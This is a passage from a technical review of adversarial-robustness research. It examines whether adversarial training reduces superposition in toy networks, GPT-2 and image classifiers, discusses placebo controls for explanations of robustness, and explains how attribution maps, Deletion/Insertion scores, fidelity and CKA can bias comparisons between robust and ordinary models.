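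The date task also gives reason to doubt the name task, where accuracy above 99% shows only that the model usually prefers the right name to the wrong one. Faithfulness depends on the size of that preference. If one model preferred the right name by 4 on average and the other by 2, both could have 99% accuracy, and the second might have lost refinements as well. The models should therefore match in the quantity the circuit has to reproduce, which here is the average preference.

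### What the pair does not match

The two models get the same number of updates, but adversarial training uses more compute. Each adversarial update takes ten forward-backward passes for the attack, one for the perturbed text and one for the clean text, so it needs about twelve times the compute of a standard update. This is probably not the most serious mismatch.

The standard and adversarial models may also have moved different distances from the checkpoint. The standard model probably changed little, because it continued with GPT-2's original objective and similar text. The adversarial models had to adapt to inputs they had never seen. Any training that moves GPT-2 far from its starting point might remove rarely used features and minor connections, whether or not it makes the model robust. A model trained on random perturbations of the same size would help test this, but Elimadi did not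 train one.

Each setting also had only one training run. All seven models used the same random seed, and Elimadi acknowledges that the variation between runs is unknown. This matters most for the standard model, because all six adversarial models are compared with it. If its circuit were unusually large, all six comparisons would be skewed. The second standard model, from the FineWeb pair, needed 8,000 connections for 95% instead of 16,000. The text differs as well, but the gap suggests that standard models could easily vary by a factor of two. Every circuit also comes from the same 200 prompts. Repeating the standard run several times would be the improvement that takes the least compute, since each run needs about a twelfth as much as an adversarial run.

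The search method could favour the robust model too. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change well, but here the search uses it to estimate the effect of replacing an activation entirely. Adversarial training may make the network respond more smoothly, which would make the estimates more accurate. The search would then find a small circuit in the robust model and miss an equally small one in the standard model. Elimadi sensibly limits the claim to circuits that a fixed algorithm recovers. One could check for this bias by replacing a few hundred connections one at a time in each model and comparing the real effects with the estimates.

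### Superposition as a cause of vulnerability

The lower SAE error and the smaller number of active features fit the broader hypothesis that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of superposition and become robust by reducing it. An attacker could exploit the interference that superposition creates. For example, if a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, raising each of the 50 by 0.2 raises the reading of the target feature by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many overlapping features in the same direction, but an attacker can search for inputs that do.

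*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability after finding that small networks became more vulnerable as the number of features per dimension rose. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues built small classifiers with fewer internal dimensions than classes and calculated the most effective attack from the overlaps between the classes' directions. The attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the classifier had one dimension per class, the directions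 no longer overlapped, and all 1,000 attacks failed. The experiment changes superposition directly, which a comparison of finished models can't do. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. They don't conclude that it is necessary, and they leave the effect of adversarial training to future work.

### Evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition

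Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the effect of adversarial training directly. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions with a matrix $W$ and then tries to recover them. Each column of $W$ has a length of about 1 if the network represents that feature and about 0 if it does not, so they estimated the number of features per dimension as

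$$\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{20}$$

Gorton and Lewis trained networks on data of varying sparsity, once normally and once on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained networks represented fewer features per dimension. In the pair whose overlaps they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the non-robust network. The robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so how the features are arranged seems to matter as well as how many there are.

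For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used SAE error as a substitute for this count. They took ImageNet classifiers that another group had trained at four attack strengths, including zero, and fitted SAEs with the same number of active features to each. The SAEs had lower error on more robust classifiers. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition makes activations harder for an SAE to reconstruct, and say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

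Adversarial training could lower the SAE's reconstruction error by making fewer features active at once, without changing how they share dimensions. For example, suppose two layers each have 512 dimensions and 512 features at right angles to one another, so neither layer has any superposition. If a typical picture activates 8 features in the first layer and 100 in the second, an SAE with 8 active features can reconstruct the first layer almost perfectly but not the second. Another possible explanation for the lower error is that the robust classifiers are less accurate and detect less in each picture. Matching the classifiers on accuracy would test this, though such matching brings its own complications.

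### Whether the toy result was built into its data

Elimadi used almost the same toy network in August 2026 to explain why superposition falls. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 features designated as non-robust, which left fewer features to share the same dimensions. Those 70 had an amplitude of 0.2, and the other 30 had an amplitude of 6.0. The result was the same at all four sparsity levels.

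The amplitudes and the attack limit largely determine this outcome. The attack could change the input by up to 10% of its average length. Under Elimadi's recipe for the data, that length comes to about 9 to 14, depending on sparsity, almost all of it from the 30 strong features. The limit is therefore about 0.9 to 1.4, which is five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take but only about a sixth to a quarter of a strong feature's usual active value.

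The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, so ignoring an active weak feature adds at most 0.2² = 0.04 to it. If the network represents that feature, an attack that shifts it by 0.5 adds 0.25 when the shift reaches the output unchanged. A network trained to keep the loss low under attack therefore does better without the feature. Ignoring a strong feature can add up to 36, so the network keeps strong features.

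The experiment shows that adversarial training can select features by how much they increase the loss under attack. With sufficiently sparse data, the standard network kept all 100 features, so low amplitude alone did not make it drop any. But the experiment can't show that the non-robust features of real networks disappear for the same reason, because a pattern in a photograph can be fragile even if it isn't faint. A harder test would give all 100 features the same amplitude and let the attacker change only 70 of them. If the network still dropped those 70, fragility itself would be the cause.

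Elimadi also ran an earlier experiment without designated groups, in which all features had the same amplitude. Adversarial training again made the network drop more features, so this effect doesn't depend entirely on unequal amplitudes. However, Elimadi reports only sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90 and describes this as the range in which the adversarial network consistently drops more. Choosing the range by the result makes the effect look more general than it is, because both networks drop most features at 0.70 and below and keep all of them at 0.98 and above.

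### Networks in which feature counts rise

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the same hypothesis on image classifiers and found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They trained an SAE on each layer and calculated the share $p_i$ of the total activation that belongs to feature $i$. The effective number of features is

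$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one of them has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives the amount of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task, the size of the network and the strength of the attack used in training. In small networks trained to separate just two classes of digits or clothes, adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. Among networks with a single hidden layer, the narrowest lost features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the deep layers grew to as much as four times the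 original. When the team reduced the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared.

They conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features to defend itself, while a network without it has to give some up. The pattern with width and number of classes supports this, but they did not test what the added features do, so the evidence does not show that those features defend the network. The narrowest networks may have lost features simply because they predict a single class, as the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues did. They would then have few features without being robust in any useful sense. Anyone interpreting the drop in features should first check that these networks still classify correctly.

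With three classes, whether adversarial training increased or reduced the number of features sometimes depended on the attack limit. Training with a limit of 0.1 increased the number, and training with 0.3 reduced it below that of the standard network. A comparison of one standard and one adversarial network could have shown either result, depending on the limit used.

### Differences between the studies

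| Study | Network | Measure | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Toy, 100 features in 20 dimensions | Features per dimension | Lower |
| Gorton and Lewis | ImageNet classifiers | SAE error | Lower |
| Elimadi | Toy, 30 strong and 70 weak features | Features kept | Only the 30 strong ones |
| Elimadi | GPT-2 Small | SAE features active on name prompts | 26% fewer |
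| Bereska and colleagues | Small classifiers, two classes | Effective features | Up to twice as many |
| Bereska and colleagues | Small classifiers, ten classes | Effective features | Up to 60% fewer |
| Bereska and colleagues | ResNet-18, deep layers | Effective features | Up to four times as many |

Differences in capacity could reconcile most of these results. The toy networks have to reproduce 100 features from 20 dimensions, so they have no spare capacity, and Bereska and colleagues would expect them to lose features. ImageNet classifiers may also lack spare capacity because they have to distinguish 1,000 classes, while CIFAR-10 has only ten. But this explanation is post hoc, and it depends on the size of the ImageNet networks, which is uncertain. Gorton and Lewis call them ResNet-18 but give layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which match the larger ResNet-50. Stevinson and colleagues give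 the final width of ResNet-18 as 512.

The measures could also give opposite results for the same change. Suppose a standard network has 100 equally used features, with 20 active on each picture, and its robust counterpart has 400, with 5 active on each. The effective number of features is four times as large in the robust network, but an SAE with 8 active features reconstructs that network's activations better than the standard network's. Both measurements would be correct, but Bereska and colleagues would report more superposition in the robust network, and Gorton and Lewis would report less.

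Elimadi's counts for GPT-2, 1,196 and 1,612, include only the features that became active at a few positions in prompts for one task. Over ordinary text, both models used nearly all of the 12,288 SAE features, so the robust model's smaller count does not mean that it represents fewer features overall. Using a measure that needs no SAE, Elimadi also found that the variance of the robust model's activations was more concentrated in a few directions. But concentration doesn't necessarily mean less interference. When Stevinson and colleagues trained image transformers with stronger weight decay, which penalises large parameters, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6. Attacks on these networks followed the overlaps between classes more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79.

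The scale of the activations may also affect the feature count. Bereska and colleagues trained each SAE to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed-weight penalty on the sum of its feature activations. If adversarial training doubled every activation in a layer, the squared error would grow fourfold and the penalty only twofold, which has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight. A weaker penalty can let an SAE split one feature into several and so raise the count. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations before training the SAEs, but the SAE settings that Bereska and colleagues list include no such step.

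Measuring the same networks both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurement methods. This would involve rescaling the activations of the CIFAR-10 networks, recomputing the effective number of features in the deep layers, and measuring SAE error with a fixed number of active features. If the effective number still rose while the error fell, adversarial training would have given the network more features and made fewer of them active at once. If the increase disappeared after rescaling, it would have come from the size of the activations.

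## Controls that keep the training procedure and remove the suspected cause

Robustness training changes a network in several ways at once, so comparing the network with an ordinarily trained baseline cannot show which change mattered. A placebo control tests one suspected cause by removing only that cause and keeping the rest of the training procedure. Researchers have used placebo controls, or close approximations, to test popular explanations of why some image classifiers are more robust than others.

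### Shape and robustness to corruptions

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture, and that relying on shape would make them more robust to corruptions such as noise, blur and frost. They repainted training pictures in the styles of paintings, which left the outlines mostly intact but made the textures useless for telling the classes apart. Networks trained on these stylised pictures relied more on shape and were more robust to corruptions.

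But stylised pictures are also more varied than ordinary ones, and variety alone could explain the robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) by varying shape and style separately. They turned pictures into edge maps, which show only outlines, and trained networks on these with and without painted styles on top. Each network was a ResNet-18 trained on 20 ImageNet classes. Most trained first on altered pictures and then on altered and natural pictures together. All of them classified about 87% of clean pictures correctly, so ordinary accuracy cannot explain the differences in robustness.

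The team measured reliance on shape by showing the network 100 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counting how often it classified them by shape. The last column gives the average accuracy over 15 types of corruption at five strengths.

| Altered training pictures | Painted styles | Shape answers out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
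|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 11 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | no | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylised pictures | yes | 34 | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | yes | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised pictures | yes | 62 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with natural pictures | yes | 22 | 79.0% |

The first four rows separate the two explanations. Adding painted styles raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 13.0 points for natural pictures and 9.8 points for edge maps. Replacing natural pictures with edge maps lowered accuracy by 2.7 points without styles and 5.8 points with them, although shape answers rose by 35 and 21, respectively. Across all six networks, the correlation between shape answers and accuracy is about −0.04. The most robust network gave the second-fewest shape answers, after the one trained only on natural pictures.

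The training also differed in how the loss was weighted. In the second stage, stylised pictures had the same weight as natural ones, but edge maps had only a hundredth of that weight, because a larger weight reduced clean accuracy. Stylised edge maps had the same small weight and still helped, so the weight alone doesn't explain why plain edge maps didn't. The network trained on plain edge maps also kept its strong preference for shape, which should have made it robust if shape preference is what produces robustness.

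Mummadi and colleagues found the same pattern with 200 classes and with several larger or different architectures. They conclude that stylisation works as a strong form of augmentation and that reliance on shape is mostly a by-product. Stylised training still increases both shape-based answers and robustness, as originally observed. Taking the styles from other ImageNet pictures worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. The team suggests that the best training pictures vary a lot in appearance but stay close to natural ones. This fits the success of the blended pictures, but they did not test it separately.

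A further experiment suggests that the non-robust network already had much of what it needed to classify corrupted pictures. The team froze the convolutional filters of the network trained on natural pictures and adjusted only the scale and offset of each channel, using pictures with one type of corruption at a time. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on blurred pictures and from 66.6% to 81.0% on frosted ones. The network trained on the same corruption it was tested on, so these gains don't show robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. They do show that fixed filters can support much better performance when the network weights their outputs differently. A researcher who compared only which features a robust and a non-robust network contain could easily miss this difference.

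### Self-attention and the robustness of transformers

Researchers who found transformers more robust than convolutional networks often credited self-attention, which lets every patch of a picture exchange information with every other. Bai and colleagues removed the transformer's advantage under adversarial attack by changing the convolutional network's activation function, and removed the transformer's advantage under patch attack by changing the augmentation. The transformer's advantage under distribution shift was harder to remove. They tested it by comparing DeiT-S, a small transformer, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, on corrupted pictures, and on pictures with the texture replaced by a painted style. All four networks in the table trained for 100 passes over ImageNet.

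| | ImageNet-A | Corruption error (lower is better) | Stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, its usual recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, the transformer's recipe | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, the best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

The best recipe closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two tests. That is a larger role than Bai and colleagues give it when they conclude that the recipe has only subtle effects here and that the architecture is the key. They chose that recipe by its results on these same tests, which slightly favours ResNet-50, but ImageNet-A is biased against ResNet-50 by design.

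Some of the advantage still remained. When the team trained each network to imitate the other's outputs, robustness depended mostly on the student's architecture rather than on its teacher. ResNet-50 reached 5.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, much worse than the transformer it imitated, while a transformer that imitated ResNet-50 reached 10.9%, compared with its teacher's 4.5%.

That doesn't show that self-attention is the cause, because transformers differ from ResNets in many other ways. For example, they cut the picture into separate patches at the start and use fewer activation and normalisation layers. The missing control was a network with these other features but no self-attention. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) built several such networks in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* Each had the same training recipe as DeiT-S and used about the same amount of computation per picture.

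| | Clean pictures | Stylised | Corruption error (lower is better) | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| ResNet with redesigned blocks | 80.0% | 10.8% | 47.7 | 41.9% | 29.4% |
| The same, with 16-pixel patches | 77.9% | 17.2% | 42.5 | 44.9% | 32.4% |

Redesigning the blocks raised the ResNet's clean accuracy to the transformer's level. The redesigned network matched the transformer on renditions and sketches, but not on stylised or corrupted pictures. When it also cut the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it beat DeiT-S on all four shifted tests, despite having lower clean accuracy. Larger convolutional filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers also helped. The best network combined all the changes and reached 18.6% on stylised pictures and 33.0% on sketches.

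Self-attention is therefore not necessary for this level of robustness. It may still contribute to the robustness of DeiT-S, because a convolutional network could be equally robust for other reasons. Wang, Bai and colleagues kept the convolutional designs that did best on the robustness tests but did not search for a better transformer in the same way, so their results don't show that convolutional networks are generally more robust.

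*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) objects to equalising the training recipes at all, because a recipe can suit one architecture and handicap the other. For example, when Bai and colleagues trained for 300 passes instead of 100, with the transformer's full recipe, DeiT-S gained 3.1 points of clean accuracy and ResNet-50 gained only 1.2. The two had looked equally accurate at 100 passes partly because the transformer had not had its usual training.

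Pinto and colleagues instead compared recent transformers and convolutional networks, each trained with its own standard recipe, and found no clear winner. They also tested whether self-attention keeps a network from relying on superficial cues, using training images that joined a handwritten digit to a more complex picture, such as a car. Either half was enough to identify the class. Randomising the digits at test time reduced accuracy to about chance (48–53%) for all 13 networks, while randomising the other half left it above 95%. Both kinds of network had learned to use the simpler digits and ignore the more complex pictures.

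Comparing architectures that were each trained with their own recipe is useful for choosing a classifier, but explaining a mechanism requires holding the training recipe fixed and checking that it doesn't severely reduce one network's performance. The result of Wang, Bai and colleagues is convincing on this point because they used a recipe designed for the transformer, and the convolutional networks still caught up.

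The explanation may also not apply to other kinds of robustness. *Robust Principles* (2023) found that both patches and a more gradual reduction of the image's resolution made ResNet-50 more robust to adversarial attacks than its usual first stage did, but the gradual reduction worked significantly better. Explaining robustness in general by a network's use of patches would therefore be wrong for adversarial attacks.

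### Random perturbations and model metamers

Feather and colleagues used random perturbations as a control in their study of model metamers, synthetic inputs that a network treats as equivalent to a natural one. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not have the same benefit. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose among 16 categories. The difference between the two kinds of training was large in both ResNet-50 and AlexNet (p < 0.0001, partial η² above 0.86 in every comparison). Even after adversarial training, late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images.

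The team repeated the experiment with networks that recognise spoken words. Adversarial training improved recognition in four of five networks when the perturbations altered the sound wave, and the improvement was larger when they altered the cochleagram, a representation of sound modelled on the inner ear. Random perturbations again did not have the same effect. The effect of adversarial training appeared in two senses and several architectures, so a peculiarity of one network is unlikely to explain it.

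Other controls changed how the metamers were made or what data the networks were trained on. Because metamers from ordinary networks look like noise, one control added a preference for smooth images to the search. This made the metamers more recognisable, but not as much as adversarial training did. Training on stylised pictures made no significant difference, so reliance on texture does not explain the problem either.

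Other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks better than those of ordinary ones. Feather and colleagues infer from this that ordinary networks are insensitive to differences in ways peculiar to each network, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Late-stage metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but metamers generated to match several networks at once could be recognisable, even when none of the networks was robust.

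Recognisability also depends on how one searches for the images. A network treats a vast number of images as equivalent to a given photograph, and an algorithm finds only some of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search and compared the resulting images with metamers. For the late layers of ordinary networks, the images from this search were far easier to classify than the metamers, although they differed more from the original photograph. Other networks classified the images in this comparison, so people might see them differently. The random-perturbation control still shows that adversarial training changes which metamers the usual search finds, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks have only unrecognisable ones.

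### A comparison of brain models without this control

Neuroscientists use image networks to predict brain activity by fitting a linear function from a network's activations to the responses in a brain scan. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, attacked such models to see how easily their predictions change. They used scans of four people and three brain regions, including one that responds strongly to faces. Image changes too small for a person to notice could drastically alter the predictions of ordinary networks. The predictions of adversarially trained ("robustified") networks were much more stable. Attacks on these networks also transferred better to other models, and large enough attacks changed the pictures meaningfully, such as by making them look more or less like faces.

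The study uses random noise only as a control for the attacks. Noise of the same size as an attack hardly changed a model's prediction, which shows that the direction of the attack matters for a trained model. Because none of the networks were trained on random perturbations, the study can't show whether the meaningful changes came from adversarial training specifically or would have come from training on any slightly altered pictures. The results on metamers make the second explanation less likely, but they concern a different property.

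Its other baselines are good. The robust networks are all ResNet-50s trained at several attack strengths, and the ordinary models include a ResNet-50 as well, so robust and ordinary networks can be compared without a difference in architecture. But the comparison of the altered pictures has another gap, because McNeal and Ratan Murty used much larger perturbations for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones to change all predictions by the same amount. The changes to the ordinary networks' pictures were too small to see, so nobody could judge whether they were meaningful. Enlarging them to the size of the robust networks' perturbations would show whether they still look like noise.

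The claim that robust networks are closer to the brain also needs to be tested with new brain recordings. The attacks changed the models' predictions, but the study did not show the altered pictures to people in a scanner. McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge this and present the pictures as predictions for future experiments.

### Designing a placebo control

The first step is to list everything the training procedure does. Adversarial training shows the network altered images, limits the size of the alterations, chooses their direction to raise the loss, makes the examples harder and uses extra compute. If the researcher suspects that the direction is the cause, the control should change the direction and keep as much of the rest as possible.

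Random perturbations keep the size but make the examples much easier. For a small perturbation $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$, the change in the loss is approximately $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture's $d$ colour values. The largest possible increase and the typical change in a random direction are therefore

$$\Delta L_{\text{adversarial}}\approx\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert \qquad\qquad |\Delta L_{\text{random}}|\approx\frac{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

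A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $d=150{,}528$, so to a first approximation, a random perturbation typically changes the loss by about 1/388 as much as an adversarial perturbation of the same size, and half the time it lowers the loss. A control therefore cannot easily match both size and difficulty, because a random perturbation large enough to raise the loss by the same amount would obscure the picture with noise.

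One control could compute an adversarial perturbation for every picture in a batch and then apply each perturbation to a different picture. This keeps the perturbations' size, their visual patterns and the computation needed to find them, but breaks the link between each perturbation and the picture it was computed for. A second control could make the training examples harder without an attack, for instance by blurring them or hiding parts of them until the training loss matches that of adversarial training. If a property appears in the adversarially trained network but in neither control, then neither the patterns alone nor the difficulty alone explains it.

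Before looking inside the networks, the researcher has to check that each control worked as intended. A perturbation made for one picture can sometimes fool a network on another, so the first control might make the network somewhat robust. Feather and colleagues confirmed that their adversarially trained networks were more robust than those trained on random perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues checked that their edge-map networks had the suspected ingredient, a preference for shape. They confirmed this with a second test, in which they cut pictures into pieces and shuffled them. The edge-map network lost more accuracy than the one trained on stylised pictures, as expected if it relied more on overall shape. Without this check, a lack of robustness could have meant that the edge maps had failed to teach shape.

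It also helps to train the control at several strengths. If one level of random noise has no effect, the level may have been too low. But if the property is absent at every level up to the point where clean accuracy drops, weak noise is no longer a plausible explanation for its absence.

Even a good placebo control removes the effects of the suspected cause along with the cause itself. In the metamer experiments, networks trained on random perturbations lacked both the adversarial direction and the robustness it produces, so this control alone could not show whether recognisable metamers come from robustness or from something else that adversarial training does. Feather and colleagues had to compare robust networks with one another to find that robustness itself was probably not responsible.

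A placebo control can also have its own effect. A network trained on images with added random noise may become robust to noise but remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks. It would then be a suitable non-robust baseline for studying adversarial examples, but not for studying corruptions.

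## Measuring both models with the same instrument

A comparison of two models that differ only in their robustness training can still be misleading, because the tool used to study their internals may work better on one than on the other. Attribution maps, similarity scores and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can all cause this problem.

### Gradient maps

An attribution map scores each pixel of an image by its importance to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the input gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the predicted class's score. These maps often trace the object clearly in adversarially trained networks but tend to be noisy in ordinary ones. A noisy map alone does not show that the ordinary network bases its answers on irrelevant pixels.

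Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are really the most informative. They used a trained network's maps to make two new versions of its dataset. One kept only the highest-ranked share $k$ of the pixels in each picture, and the other kept only the lowest-ranked share. They then trained a new network on each version and compared the test accuracies:

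$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{acc}(\text{top }k)-\mathrm{acc}(\text{bottom }k)$$

A random ranking gives zero on average. The difference was generally positive for adversarially trained networks, and it grew with the attack limit used in training. It was negative for ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest.

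This test measures how useful the pixels are to a newly trained network, but the original network may have used them differently. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew in advance which pixels were informative. Each picture has a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square patch, stacked in random order, and the patch looks the same in both classes. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test pictures correctly, and blanking out the patch changed almost none of their answers, so both relied on the digit. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted the patch as well, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. A researcher who saw only the gradients would have wrongly concluded that the ordinary networks used the patch.

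The ordinary networks' gradients highlighted the patch because it occupied a place where other pictures had a digit. When the digit was always at the top, they highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call this effect feature leakage and reproduce it in a simpler problem whose input is ten numbers. One of the first five numbers equals the label, +1 or −1, and all the others are zero. A network can classify these inputs perfectly by adding the first five numbers. Its gradient is then equally large for all five, including the four that are zero.

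If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35, the sum can shift by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75. This is more than the 1 that the label contributes, so adding the numbers no longer works. A network can still classify the inputs if it ignores small values and responds only to large ones. Its gradient is then zero at the four uninformative positions. In this experiment, the adversarially trained network's gradient did highlight only the informative number. The two kinds of network thus respond differently to small changes, but they don't necessarily base their answers on different parts of the input.

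### Gradients and decision boundaries

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2022) explain the cleaner maps geometrically in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. A decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to this boundary, so it shows the most direct way to change the prediction. Many deep networks instead divide the input space into regions and compute a different linear function in each. The gradient at an image depends only on the region containing it, and the nearest decision boundary may lie in another region, where the gradient has a different direction.

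This matters less if the gradient changes slowly. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient at picture $x$, and $n$ the gradient at $x'$, the nearest point on the boundary. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance from $x$, then

$$\lVert n-g(x)\rVert\le\lambda\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Adversarial training tends to lower $\lambda$, but it also moves the boundary further away, so the formula alone doesn't show that robust networks have better-aligned gradients. The measurements suggest that they do. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 in the ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 in three robust ones. However, this distance also shrinks when the gradients are shorter, as they usually are in robust networks, so comparing the angles between the gradients would be more convincing.

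The explanation also led to a new kind of map, which uses gradients at the nearest boundary or along the path from there to the picture. These maps were sharper and more concentrated on the object, even for non-robust networks, so at least part of the robust networks' apparent advantage comes from where one computes the gradient. Alignment with the boundary is not the whole explanation, since its correlations with four measures of how well a map located the object ranged from −0.19 to 0.46. The new maps also depend on an adversarial attack to find the boundary, so they can be wrong if the attack works poorly on one of the two networks.

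### Scores that favour one kind of model

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures, using nine attribution methods. They used only pictures that both versions of an architecture classified correctly, so that errors by one network could not distort the comparison. They checked how well each attribution map located the object, using a box drawn by a person as the reference. The robust networks did significantly better only with gradient-based methods, and there was no significant difference with methods based on the last convolutional layer's activations or on the effect of hiding parts of the picture.

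Two other common scores gave contradictory results, with the robust networks always doing better than the ordinary ones on Deletion and worse on Insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of their importance on the map and averages the probability of the original class as they are removed. A lower average is better, because removing important pixels should reduce the probability quickly. Insertion starts with a blank picture and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher average is better.

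The likely reason is that the robust networks were less confident. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave its answers an average probability of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the robust one. Suppose the two networks have identical maps, and that in both tests the probability averages half its value on the full picture. The ordinary network then scores 0.445 on both tests and the robust network scores 0.28. Because a higher score is better on Insertion and a lower score is better on Deletion, the ordinary network wins the first test and the robust network wins the second. In the real data, a network's average confidence correlated at 0.88 with its average Deletion score. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare networks whose confidence differs. Dividing each score by the confidence on the full picture would remove the bias in this example, but it would not be enough if the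 probabilities also fall at different rates for other reasons.

Another option is to find a robust network that is as confident as the ordinary one. The study included two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial pictures, with average confidences of 0.90 and 0.91. Their Deletion scores were similar to the ordinary network's, as one would expect if this score mostly reflects confidence. Both networks were about 77% accurate on clean pictures. Under a seven-step attack, their accuracies were 69.0% and 73.6%, compared with 36.1% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Accuracy this high under attack may be due to gradient masking, which should be checked before anyone uses these networks as robust models.

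Text classifiers have a similar problem. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, examined a score called fidelity. One hides the words of a text in order of importance until the predicted class changes. If this takes $C_j$ of the $n_j$ words (strictly, tokens) in text $j$, the fidelity over $J$ texts is

$$\text{Fidelity}=1-\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{C_j}{n_j}$$

A text contributes a fidelity of 80% if the prediction changes after 4 of 20 words, and zero if it never changes. On a set of Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic, the language models BERT and RoBERTa classified about equally well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that accounts for rare classes) of 90.3 and 90.7. But their fidelities were 30.4% and 11.8%. RoBERTa's prediction never changed for 86% of the texts, compared with 9% for BERT.

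Crothers and colleagues consider scores like these suitable for comparing explanation methods on the same model, but not for comparing models, although an earlier study had taken lower scores as a sign that RoBERTa is less interpretable. One reason is that about 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. A model that keeps its prediction is usually right, so the score penalises a form of robustness. Another reason is that texts with many hidden words look unlike anything in the training data, and models can react to them unpredictably.

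### What CKA measures

Similarity scores raise a different problem, because they depend heavily on the inputs. Linear CKA, whose formula appeared in the first section, can also be written in terms of pairs of inputs. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the centred activation vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$ in one network, and $K'_{ij}$ the same for the other network. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}'^2}}$$

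This is the cosine similarity between two tables. It is high if pairs of pictures with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other.

A few inputs can dominate CKA. Suppose two unrelated networks each represent 99 pictures by vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in ten dimensions. Their CKA is about 0.09. Now add one picture to which both networks respond with a vector of length 10, in a direction that no other picture uses. CKA rises to about 0.91, although the networks are still unrelated on 99% of the pictures. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also found that CKA between networks approaches 1 as they become wider, so comparing wide robust networks with narrow ordinary ones would bias the result towards finding the robust ones more similar to each other.

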